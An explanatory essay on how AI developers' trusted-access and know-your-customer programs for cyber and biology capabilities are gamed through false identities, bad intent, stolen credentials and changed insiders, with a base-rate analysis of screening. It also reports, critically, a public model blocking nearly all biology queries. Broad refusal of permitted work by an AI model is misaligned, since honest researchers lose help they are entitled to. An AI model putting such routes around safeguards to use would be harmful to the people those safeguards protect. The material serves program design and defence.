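# How trusted-access and know-your-customer programs for dangerous AI capabilities are gamed, and how to run one that holds up

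## What trusted-access programs are and the four ways they are gamed

A trusted-access program gives vetted users model capabilities, or reduced safeguards, that an AI developer does not give ordinary users. OpenAI and Anthropic each run several. Most of them date from 2026, and nearly all concern computer security or biology. For example, a program might admit penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems. A tester in the program can get a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, from a model that would refuse the same request from an unvetted user.

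### Why the user matters as well as the request

Developers began by restricting requests. They train models to refuse plainly harmful ones and run classifiers, separate programs that scan the traffic and block whatever looks dangerous. This works tolerably well when the wording reveals the user's purpose, but in computer security the wording often doesn't. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code." An engineer could type that to patch the code before somebody attacks it, and a thief who has copied the code could type it to plan an attack. No classifier can tell the two apart from the sentence alone. An ability like this, useful for both legitimate work and serious harm, is called a dual-use capability.

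A developer that looks only at the text will therefore either help the thief or hold up the engineer. OpenAI conceded that its earlier restrictions had held up people like the engineer. Anthropic accepts this drawback on its public models. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says their safeguards block most cyber work, including legitimate work.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved users can reach, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote the test itself, and completing a request is not the same as causing harm, but the gap is a fair measure of what a user gains from a mistaken approval. Anthropic's public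 Claude Fable 5.2 and restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. They are one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains, and Fable blocks or limits work in risky areas.

By April 2026 OpenAI was arguing, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), that risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access, as well as on the model. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), described this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. That description is about right, although approved users still face limits on what they may ask. Anthropic, for example, forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level of its cyber program.

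A program can also serve defenders without trusting them very far, by giving them the model's results but no direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) says the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product runs Mythos over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, without the customer ever prompting Mythos. Each defender whose needs are met this way is one fewer applicant to vet, so anyone designing a program should probably ask how many of its applicants need more than that.

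### The programs as they stand in December 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced its first identity check, for organizations that use its API, the interface through which developers build its models into their own software. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* reports that an organization must provide a government-issued ID from a supported country, and that each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. The check ties an account to an ID but doesn't establish what the account is for. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warned IT Brew that this kind of entry check could produce "a false sense of security".

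Trusted Access for Cyber followed on February 5, 2026, as a pilot. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, while teams that needed more permissive models applied to an invite-only track. In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less. The first organizations, listed in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), were mostly large banks and security firms, including JPMorgan Chase, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. The name Daybreak dates from May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), and on August 10 OpenAI divided the program into two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, each with its own permissions, entry requirements and limits. The newest restricted model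 is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on November 5 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. At first only a small number of approved customers can use it, because of fears that it could be misused, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026).

Anthropic started instead with a short list of large institutions. Project Glasswing opened in early April 2026, when about 50 partners received Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. It chose the new organizations by how much harm an attack on them could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification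 Program, which at first offered a single level of access to less powerful models. On October 6 it rebuilt that program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. During 2026 a US export-control directive also forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, and the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations only after the government approved.

Trusted-access programs for biology have had less publicity. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology, with stronger safeguards. Those safeguards got in the way of researchers, so OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a few of them fuller access. It is limited to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company and can show biosafety and security controls. OpenAI handles access separately for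 GPT-Rosalind, a model it built for life-science research. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* opened the model to vetted developers of biodefense tools and to selected US government and allied partners. At Anthropic, researchers apply for the biological capabilities of Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

| Program or tier | Who may apply | What approval changes |
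|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some general models; the newest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models including the newest; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
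| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 25 users | Testing of critical systems such as power grids; Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |
| Life Science Research Special Access (OpenAI) | Selected institutions | More detailed dual-use answers, but no help with weaponization |
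| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Biodefense developers, government partners | A specialized life-science model |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life-science researchers | Mythos 5.2's capabilities in biology |

In their cyber programs, both companies limit individuals to the lower tier, although OpenAI notes that a few have Red access as an exception. How much the lower tier unlocks differs between programs. GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0% of the advanced requests described above, barely more than without Blue, because the model's training still led it to refuse. Blue mostly removes the outer screening that gets in the way of routine defensive work. So at OpenAI, at least for the August models, the decisions with serious consequences if wrong were those about who got Red access.

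Quick decisions also limit vetting. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a target of two days for a decision on Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and warns that demand is lengthening the wait for Red Team Access. OpenAI wants to automate its decisions over time. Two days leaves little time for investigation, so decisions at the bottom tier depend a good deal on documents and on what applicants write about themselves.

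Google, Microsoft and Amazon take part mostly as sellers of other companies' models. OpenAI announced in *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* that eligible customers can reach both Daybreak tiers through Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic lets applicants link accounts on Google's and Microsoft's clouds. OpenAI has acknowledged that on third-party platforms it may have less information about the user and the purpose of a request. Google and Microsoft have also run narrower schemes of their own. Microsoft has for years required customers to apply before it relaxes content filters on its Azure OpenAI service, and in April 2025 Google offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini, to selected organizations for research. These schemes differ from the permission settings that both companies sell to business customers, which let an employer decide which of its staff may use a model but don't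 involve vetting the employer.

### Know your customer

OpenAI names "strong KYC and identity verification" among the criteria for its cyber program. KYC, or know your customer, is the duty to establish who a customer is and to keep checking that the customer's activity fits. It comes from banking, where governments imposed it in stages to make money laundering harder. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. In 1990 the Financial Action Task Force, set up by the G7 countries a year earlier, called on governments to make banks identify their customers. The Patriot Act of 2001 required US banks to have a formal identification program. Only in 2016 did the Treasury's financial-crime bureau spell out that banks must find out who owns or controls a company that opens an account, understand what the account is for, and keep monitoring it.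 By then, criminals had had decades to learn that a shell company with valid papers passes an identity check. OpenAI's 2025 verification resembles the identity checks that banks used before the 2016 rule. A consultant interviewed by IT Brew compared it to the KYC rules for cryptocurrency.

### Who tries to get in, and what they can spend

How strong a check needs to be depends on who is trying to get past it. In 2024 the research organization RAND published a scale of attackers who might steal a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. RAND allowed an amateur up to $1,000 and several days, and a capable professional working alone up to $10,000 and several weeks. A crime syndicate got ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. A leading state service got up to $10 million for a standard operation and up to $1 billion for a top-priority one. Fraud on an application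 form costs far less than stealing weights, so these budgets are useful as a rough guide to how much attackers' resources differ, not as the price of getting into Daybreak.

The weakest adversary is the curious outsider, who wants to see the restricted model, perhaps to boast about it, and gives up when the process becomes tedious or requires a real name. A lone offender may have no more money but has a reason to persist, and quite possibly a clean record and a genuine passport. Criminal groups can buy stolen identities and accounts in bulk, but they treat access as a business expense and will stop when it costs more than it earns. Raising the price therefore works best against them.

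A commercial competitor can outspend most criminals but has to worry about its reputation and legal risk. It often wants the model's output in bulk, to train or improve its own model. According to IT Brew, Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. A competitor can do this without asking any dangerous questions, so a monitor designed to detect cyberattacks could miss it.

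State intelligence services are especially hard to screen out. They can found a real company, staff it with qualified people, let it trade honestly for a year and then apply for access. Document checks won't catch this because every document is genuine.

The most any of them should be willing to spend on access to a restricted model depends on how much it adds to the best alternative, and that amount falls as the alternatives improve. The alternatives include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's control. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that view, a trusted-access program gives defenders a head start, and its checks have to hold for as long as that head start is useful.

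### The four routes

All these adversaries can gain access in the same four ways. First, the developer may approve someone whose application is false. Second, it may approve someone whose application is true but who means harm. Third, a rightly approved user may pass the access on or have it stolen. Fourth, a user may change after being approved. An attacker needs only one of these and will tend to choose the easiest, so a developer that spends its whole budget on checking passports may do little more than raise the price of a stolen login.

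The first route is to borrow a real person's identity or a real employer's name. A seventeen-year-old who buys beer with an older cousin's driver's license is doing this, and so is someone with no security job who applies as a member of a bank's security team. Approving an applicant the developer should have refused is a false admission, and refusing one it should have approved is a false refusal. Two steps guard against this route. Identity proofing establishes that the applicant is a real, particular person, usually from documents and a live image. Verification of the institution then establishes that the employer exists and that the applicant works there. Either step can fail without an attacker. OpenAI has removed access from a number of individual Daybreak Blue accounts because of a technical error in its verification process, and asked the holders to apply again. OpenAI did not say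 in its notice whether it should have turned any of them down.

The second route is to apply under a real identity and lie only about intentions, much as a man might rent a van in his own name and use it for a burglary. Lone offenders with clean records and state front companies both get in this way, and better identity checks don't stop them. Reviewers can examine the stated purpose before approval, for example by asking whether a firm does penetration testing and for whom. A purpose is harder to fake at higher tiers, but nobody can verify at approval what an applicant will do later. The program therefore also has to monitor use after approval, which is why Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its cyber program, except for some organizations that already had an exemption.

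The third route is to use access that was approved for someone else, which works when the system checks the credential rather than the person using it. The holder may pass on properly approved access, which is called diversion, a term borrowed from export control, or an outsider may steal it. Litan raised the risk of theft in objecting to OpenAI's check in 2025, saying that criminals simply hijack the credential of someone who has already passed. Outsiders have already gotten into one of these programs this way, reaching Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month it launched. Developers can counter this route by controlling the access itself. OpenAI forbids approved users to resell Daybreak or pass it to third parties, and since October 1, 2026 it has required every individual user to hold a physical security key, a small device that proves possession at sign-in. The key makes theft harder,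 but if a user lends it along with the password, OpenAI can rely only on the contract and whatever its monitoring detects.

The fourth route is the approved insider, a person who passes vetting and later misuses the access. One example is a bookkeeper who uses the company card honestly for ten years, then runs up gambling debts and misuses it. The vetting was right when the company did it, and a better application form would not have kept the bookkeeper out. Many of the changes along this route are more ordinary. A tester leaves the firm and the account stays open, or a new owner buys the firm and nobody tells the developer. The remedy is continuous vetting, meaning ongoing automated checks on approved people instead of a review every few years, together with a working way to withdraw access. Both companies can withdraw access, and OpenAI already does so when an individual user switches off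 the required account security or no longer has a qualifying key registered. OpenAI's systems can detect those changes, but a new employer or a new debt doesn't show up in the account settings.

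## Deciding what to restrict, for whom, and how to treat refused applicants

Before vetting anyone, a developer has to decide which of its model's abilities to restrict. That choice largely determines how many people apply and how much each approval is worth to a thief, so a mistake here makes every later check harder. The case for restricting an ability is strongest when misuse could do great harm and the model would let a bad actor do much more than they could without it. The main drawback is that honest people who need the ability for their work must apply or go without.

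### Sorting abilities by risk

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It is a detailed scheme for deciding who may use AI models trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins. The framework sorts these tools into four risk levels, then considers how the user will get access. Someone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards and pass it on. With API access, the user never holds the model and the developer can monitor requests. The framework therefore admits API users on easier terms, in effect treating the tool as one level less dangerous.

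| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a monitored API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
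| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

To count as "identifiable, legitimate", a user needs little more than a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with an institution or group that has some interest in such tools. A user who must also have a reason for access gives stronger proof of identity, such as a government ID or a video call, and shows a link to the scientific community, such as publications. If access is tied to a specific project, the developer checks grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that sell synthetic DNA are stricter with their riskiest orders and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

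Carter and Butchello drew the framework from interviews and a workshop with developers and biosecurity experts. They didn't test how often the checks would stop a bad applicant, and they acknowledge that the field has no settled method for assigning a tool to a level. The framework's more lenient treatment of monitored access also depends on someone actually monitoring it.

A general model such as Claude doesn't fit on any one level, because it can both explain a protein to a student and help design one. Its developer therefore has to sort requests instead of models, so that each access tier allows different kinds of request.

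### How many tiers to have

Anthropic sorts its cyber tiers by how closely the work resembles a real attack. Defense Access has no default limit on users, but the two tiers above it, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, are capped. An organization in either of those tiers can add people later without a new application, but only from the team it named. If it exceeds its cap in the developer console, it loses the access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Higher tiers permit more dangerous techniques, but the program's general prohibitions still apply, including those on physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

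Until October 2026 the program had a single level. With a single level, every approval opens everything the program offers. A freelance bug hunter's account gives a thief the same access as the account of a firm that tests power grids, and it is probably easier to steal. The developer must also either vet bug hunters as strictly as grid testers or admit grid testers with only the checks suited to bug hunters. Separate tiers let reviewers concentrate on the few applicants who want the most dangerous abilities.

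Tiers encourage applicants, even honest ones, to ask for more access than they need, because they don't want to be blocked halfway through a job. Anthropic asks applicants for Specialized Access to list what they can't accomplish with Red Team Access, and warns that running critical infrastructure doesn't qualify an organization by itself. Asking what an applicant can't do with the tier below is sensible at every tier above the lowest. This also suggests that a new tier is worth adding only if both its permissions and the evidence it requires differ from those of the tier below. If it grants more access for the same documents, anyone who can get into the tier below can get into it too.

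### What happens when the block is too broad

Anthropic launched its public model Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier detected one, the system sent it to a less capable model, Opus 5, which the company calls falling back. Anthropic defended the decision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company had been more selective in 2025, when its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. By 2026 its model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic accepted many more wrongly blocked requests in order to release it.

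A block that broad harms the access program as well as users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 honest people and ten dangerous ones apply for an exemption, and reviewers have 5,000 hours, or about half an hour per applicant. If the developer narrows the block so that only 1,000 honest people need to apply, reviewers have about five hours per applicant to find the same ten dangerous people. Even at a low error rate, reviewers would also wrongly refuse far more honest people in the larger pool. And when students, patients, nurses and hobbyists are all applying, a vague or unusual explanation doesn't stand out.

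On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the block. With advice from experts inside and outside the company, it rewrote the rules used to train the classifier, describing benign uses in detail, and retrained it. In its own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, and clinicians could get help with more of their work, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. The people who still need an exemption are mostly professional scientists, who tend to have employers, publications and projects that a reviewer can check. Anthropic counted fallbacks, not applications, and was still setting up its biology access program, so the effect on the application queue is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

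Anthropic did something similar in computer security with its next model. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public could now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic also still restricted penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Attackers can use the model to look for flaws too, but Anthropic evidently accepted that risk so that ordinary defenders wouldn't have to wait for approval.

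### The open-weight objection

One objection to restriction is that anyone may be able to download an open-weight model that does the same work. The strength of this objection depends on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones, and that gap has been closing quickly in computer security.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward a working exploit for each of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the previous open-weight model, as Forkast reported. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block exploit development at all, so in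 July an attacker could use an open model with no effective restrictions, though it was much weaker than the leading US models.

Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 81% on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for K3. The US models' 76.2% average comes from a different test, so the 81% doesn't show that Moonshot is ahead of them, and the company places K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models. But anyone who cites the July results to defend a restriction is relying on a gap that has since shrunk.

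The released model would have been stronger still if Moonshot hadn't removed cyber-related material from its training. A version without the cuts scored 90.5%. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability (quoted in AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts were just about large enough to keep the released model out of the lead.

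Moonshot would probably have found it hard to cut much more without making the model worse at its main job. It kept the general coding skills, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test. A model that writes code this well will probably be fairly good at exploiting flaws in it, whatever its developer leaves out of the training data. Restraint by open-weight developers may help for a while, but a trusted-access program can't depend on it.

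The best reply to the objection is that delay and attribution are useful even when the gap is small. While only vetted defenders have the strongest model, they can find and fix flaws, and those flaws stay fixed after open models catch up. Anthropic's Glasswing partners used their head start to find thousands of serious flaws, though finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Attribution is possible because a hosted model with verified users leaves a record tying each request to an account and a name. AsiaOne notes that developers are less able to monitor or restrict use once weights are widely distributed. An attacker who wants to leave no record therefore has to use a weaker open model.

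Both benefits shrink as open models improve. When an open model does a task as well as the restricted one, the restriction no longer delays attackers, and anyone who doesn't want to leave a record can use the open model instead. A developer should therefore compare its restricted abilities with the best open-weight model at every major release, and stop restricting those where the check no longer denies attackers anything. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. These might slow the supply of strong open models if Beijing adopts them and applies them to published weights.

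The objection looks weaker in biology for now. Anthropic concluded from its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic has some interest in thinking its model unique, but it also had a commercial reason to lift the block if it could.

### What false refusals cost

Individuals can't get Red Team Access at Anthropic however good their record, so a respected freelance exploit developer has to join or found a firm to qualify. Anthropic excludes individuals because it requires organizations in that tier to have background checks and to control the devices their staff use, and a person working alone can't easily offer either. A small firm without the usual accreditations can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. New firms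 can't use this route until they have been registered for a year, even if their founders are experienced testers.

Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy favor established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a human reviewer instead of automated checks alone. Nationality can also exclude applicants before anyone reviews their evidence. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations, while it worked with the US government on admitting others. OpenAI requires a service agreement for its life-science access, which shows that an institution is a customer but is little evidence that it is safe.

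A program's refusal figures don't include people who choose not to apply. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought scientists might be reluctant to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Companies have focused most on the disadvantage to competitors of favored partners. Four employees of the cable company Comcast wrote a paper on what they call responsible advanced access, published by Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology-policy program. They argue that when a developer privately chooses who gets a powerful security model, the chosen firms gain a commercial advantage and the others can only guess why they were left out. They also worry that this leaves gaps in coverage, because no single company knows all the software that phone networks, power grids and banks depend on. Comcast is the sort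 of company that would want early access, so its staff aren't neutral, but their argument doesn't depend on their neutrality.

The Comcast authors want a public framework that answers five questions:

- Who is eligible?
- What must participants do in return?
- In what order does access expand?
- Who convenes and coordinates the participants?
- Who defines the rules, including the consequences of breaking them?

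Anthropic's cyber program answers the first two questions quite well, listing the evidence required for each tier and the security controls an organization must have. For the last two, the answer is mostly Anthropic, which can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. The US government takes part only in the top tier. The paper proposes using existing bodies as coordinators, such as the councils through which US infrastructure sectors already work with government. That might reduce favoritism among American firms, but it would do little for applicants elsewhere, such as a hospital in Ghana.

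False refusals also weaken security, because a refused defender may leave flaws unfixed or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This argument is most persuasive for the organizations that a trusted-access program turns away.

### Appeals, sponsors and lower tiers

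A developer can soften these costs in several ways, and each of them could give a bad applicant another way in.

Anthropic lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days and recommends it when something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. Its instructions don't describe a separate appeal. Reapplying is easy for an honest applicant who used the wrong account or forgot a certificate, but it also gives a dishonest one many attempts. If each false application had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, someone who applied ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. To prevent this, reviewers should read each new application beside the old ones and ask about any answer that has changed, so that the attempts aren't independent.

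An appeal in which a second reviewer examines the same evidence is safer than a revised application, because it can correct the developer's mistakes without letting the applicant improve their story. It takes more staff time, and the second reviewer must be free to disagree with the first. Either way, the developer has to decide how much to explain. Honest applicants benefit a great deal from learning which document was missing, but revealing which warning sign led to the refusal mostly helps dishonest ones.

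Sponsorship helps applicants who have little track record. An institution, such as a university, company or agency, confirms the applicant's role and takes responsibility for them. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) give research institutions this job in the first tier of a three-tier scheme for biological AI, because they think content filters work badly in a field where nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. Carter and Butchello suggest that a funder or research collaboration could vouch for its members, which might help a new laboratory unknown to reviewers.

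The weakness is that an impostor now has to persuade a busy colleague, who may be less suspicious than the developer's reviewers and has less to lose. In August 2026 Anthropic began offering free and discounted subscriptions under which a verified head of a laboratory adds the other members. Those subscriptions didn't unlock restricted biology, so adding someone carelessly did little harm. If the same arrangement covered restricted abilities, the laboratory head would be the only check on each new member.

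A developer that relies on sponsors should still verify the identity of every sponsored person, limit how many people each sponsor can bring in, and review a sponsor's own access if someone they sponsored misuses access. If the penalty for sponsors is too harsh, they will vouch only for people they already know well, excluding the outsiders sponsorship was meant to help.

Grants can serve as sponsorship without anyone planning it. In July 2026 Anthropic invited applications for research on rare diseases and said that projects likely to run into its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Such exemptions could reach small nonprofits that would struggle with an ordinary access application. But grant reviewers usually look for good science, so an exemption that comes with a grant should go through the same security review as any other.

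Giving applicants a lower tier by default is probably the safest of these remedies. An organization that asks Anthropic for Red Team Access but so far qualifies only for Defense Access gets the lower tier while the review continues. The danger depends on how much the lower tier unlocks, which was very little for Daybreak Blue on OpenAI's August models. A reviewer is more likely to make a mistake later, by treating a year without suspicious activity in the lower tier as proof that the user deserves the higher one. A patient attacker can also avoid suspicion for a year, so an upgrade should require the full evidence for the higher tier.

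Some refused applicants mainly need the work done and could have an approved firm do it. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on a customer's behalf if they get a separate approval, their staff review everything the customer receives, and the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. A small hospital could have its network tested this way without qualifying for access itself. A customer could abuse this arrangement by ordering a test of somebody else's network, so the firm has to confirm before it starts that the customer has authority over the systems.

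## Calculating how much a check can catch

However a developer sets its tiers, its checks will wrongly admit some applicants and wrongly refuse others. The developer can estimate both numbers using simple percentages before it opens the program. The estimates tend to be worse than people expect, mostly because malicious applicants are rare.

### One check

Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 applicants are malicious, and its check catches 80% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. The check stops 8 malicious applicants and admits 2. It also refuses about 500 honest applicants, so only 8 of the roughly 508 refusals, or 1.6%, are correct.

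The low figure comes from the base rate, the share of applicants who are malicious before anyone checks them. Here it is 1 in 1,000, and 5% of a very large group is far more people than 80% of a tiny one. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. To find the probability that an applicant who fails the check is malicious, divide the share of all applicants who are malicious and fail by the share of all applicants who fail:

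P(malicious, given a fail) = (0.8 × 0.001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.016

This is easier to do in your head with odds. The check fails 80% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones, so a malicious applicant is 16 times as likely to fail. Before the check, the odds that an applicant is malicious are 1 to 999. After a fail, they are 16 to 999, or about 1 to 62. No developer knows exactly what share of its applicants is malicious, but a rough estimate is enough here, because most of this check's refusals are mistaken unless that share is more than one in 17.

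An approved applicant has about a 1 in 4,700 chance of being malicious, down from 1 in 1,000 before the check. That is an improvement, but approval is less informative than it might seem because almost all applicants were honest to begin with.

A single accuracy figure hides all this. The check decides correctly in about 95% of cases, while a program that admitted everyone would be correct in 99.9%. Anyone buying a screening product should therefore ask for both the catch rate and the false-refusal rate, because a screen that refuses everybody has a perfect catch rate. *BioFirewall* (2026) makes this point about its own system for screening AI-assisted genetic design, which wrongly flagged 6.8% of 605 clearly benign genes. Screening genes is different from screening applicants, but the figure suggests that assuming a 5% false-refusal rate is not too pessimistic.

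When so few applicants are malicious, reducing false refusals raises the share of refusals that are correct more than catching every malicious applicant does. Even if the check caught all 10 malicious applicants, only 2% of refusals would be correct. If it still caught only 8 but the false refusal rate fell from 5% to 1%, the share would rise to about 7%. If the developer instead restricted fewer abilities, so that only 1,000 people applied, including the same 10 malicious ones, the share would reach about 14% with no change to the check. Two malicious applicants would still get in, but reviewers would have about 58 refusals to look into instead of 508.

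### The polygraph study

The US Department of Energy had this problem when it used polygraphs (lie detectors) to screen employees at its laboratories for spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an expert committee of the National Research Council reviewed the evidence and worked through a hypothetical case of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A polygraph test produces a score, and the agency chooses the threshold at which a score is suspicious enough to count as a fail. The committee calculated the results at several thresholds.

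| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 340 |
| Friendly | 2 | 8 | 39 |

All three rows describe the same test. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. At the friendly threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

These numbers assume a generous accuracy index of 0.90 for the polygraph. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory data and expected worse in real screening, where the questions are vaguer and a spy has more reason to practice. With an index of 0.80, a test set to catch 80% of spies would fail about 450 loyal employees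 for each spy it caught.

Failed tests among the employees are usually wrong more because guilty employees are rare than because the test is inaccurate. If an agency gave the same test at the suspicious threshold to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 4,000 guilty and 800 innocent people would fail. A failed test would then be right 83% of the time, compared with 0.5% among the employees. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a vendor's success with suspected fraudsters will carry over to ordinary applicants, for whom the same check may perform terribly.

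The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. It was particularly worried that officials in several agencies seemed to believe a pass cleared someone of suspicion. At a lenient threshold most spies would pass, and some real spies have passed. The Energy Department later cut its program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

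Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms. But as the National Research Council pointed out about a similar proposal for the FBI, it doesn't make any particular failed test more believable. For that, the smaller group has to contain a higher proportion of spies, just as narrowing a restriction leaves a higher proportion of malicious applicants.

Many automated identity and fraud checks also produce a score, so a developer makes a policy decision when it sets the threshold for passing. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the invented program, about 62 honest people fail the check for every malicious person who does. Refusing everyone who fails is worthwhile only if one false admission does more than about 62 times as much harm as one false refusal. A false admission almost certainly does that much harm if the model writes working exploits, but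 it may well not if the tier unlocks very little.

The committee declined to run this kind of calculation for the polygraph because the evidence for many of the quantities was too weak. A developer won't have good numbers either, but a rough estimate of whether the ratio is nearer 10 or 10,000 is often enough to decide.

### Adding another check

The obvious remedy is to require applicants to pass a second check as well. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and the two are independent, meaning that passing one makes an applicant no more likely to pass the other. A malicious applicant then passes both 4% of the time (20% of 20%), and expected false admissions fall from 2 to 0.4. But honest applicants now have two chances to fail, so false refusals rise to about 975.

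The developer could instead use the second check only on people who fail the first, and refuse those who fail both. The National Research Council calls this serial testing and compares it to medicine, where a cheap test selects patients for a more accurate and more expensive one. This arrangement has the opposite effect, reducing false refusals to about 25 but letting in 3.6 malicious applicants, because passing either check is enough.

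| Arrangement | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 2 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Must pass two independent checks | 0.4 | 975 | 1.0% |
| Must pass two checks that rest on the same document | Nearly 2 | Slightly over 500 | About 1.6% |
| Refused only after failing two independent checks | 3.6 | 25 | 20% |

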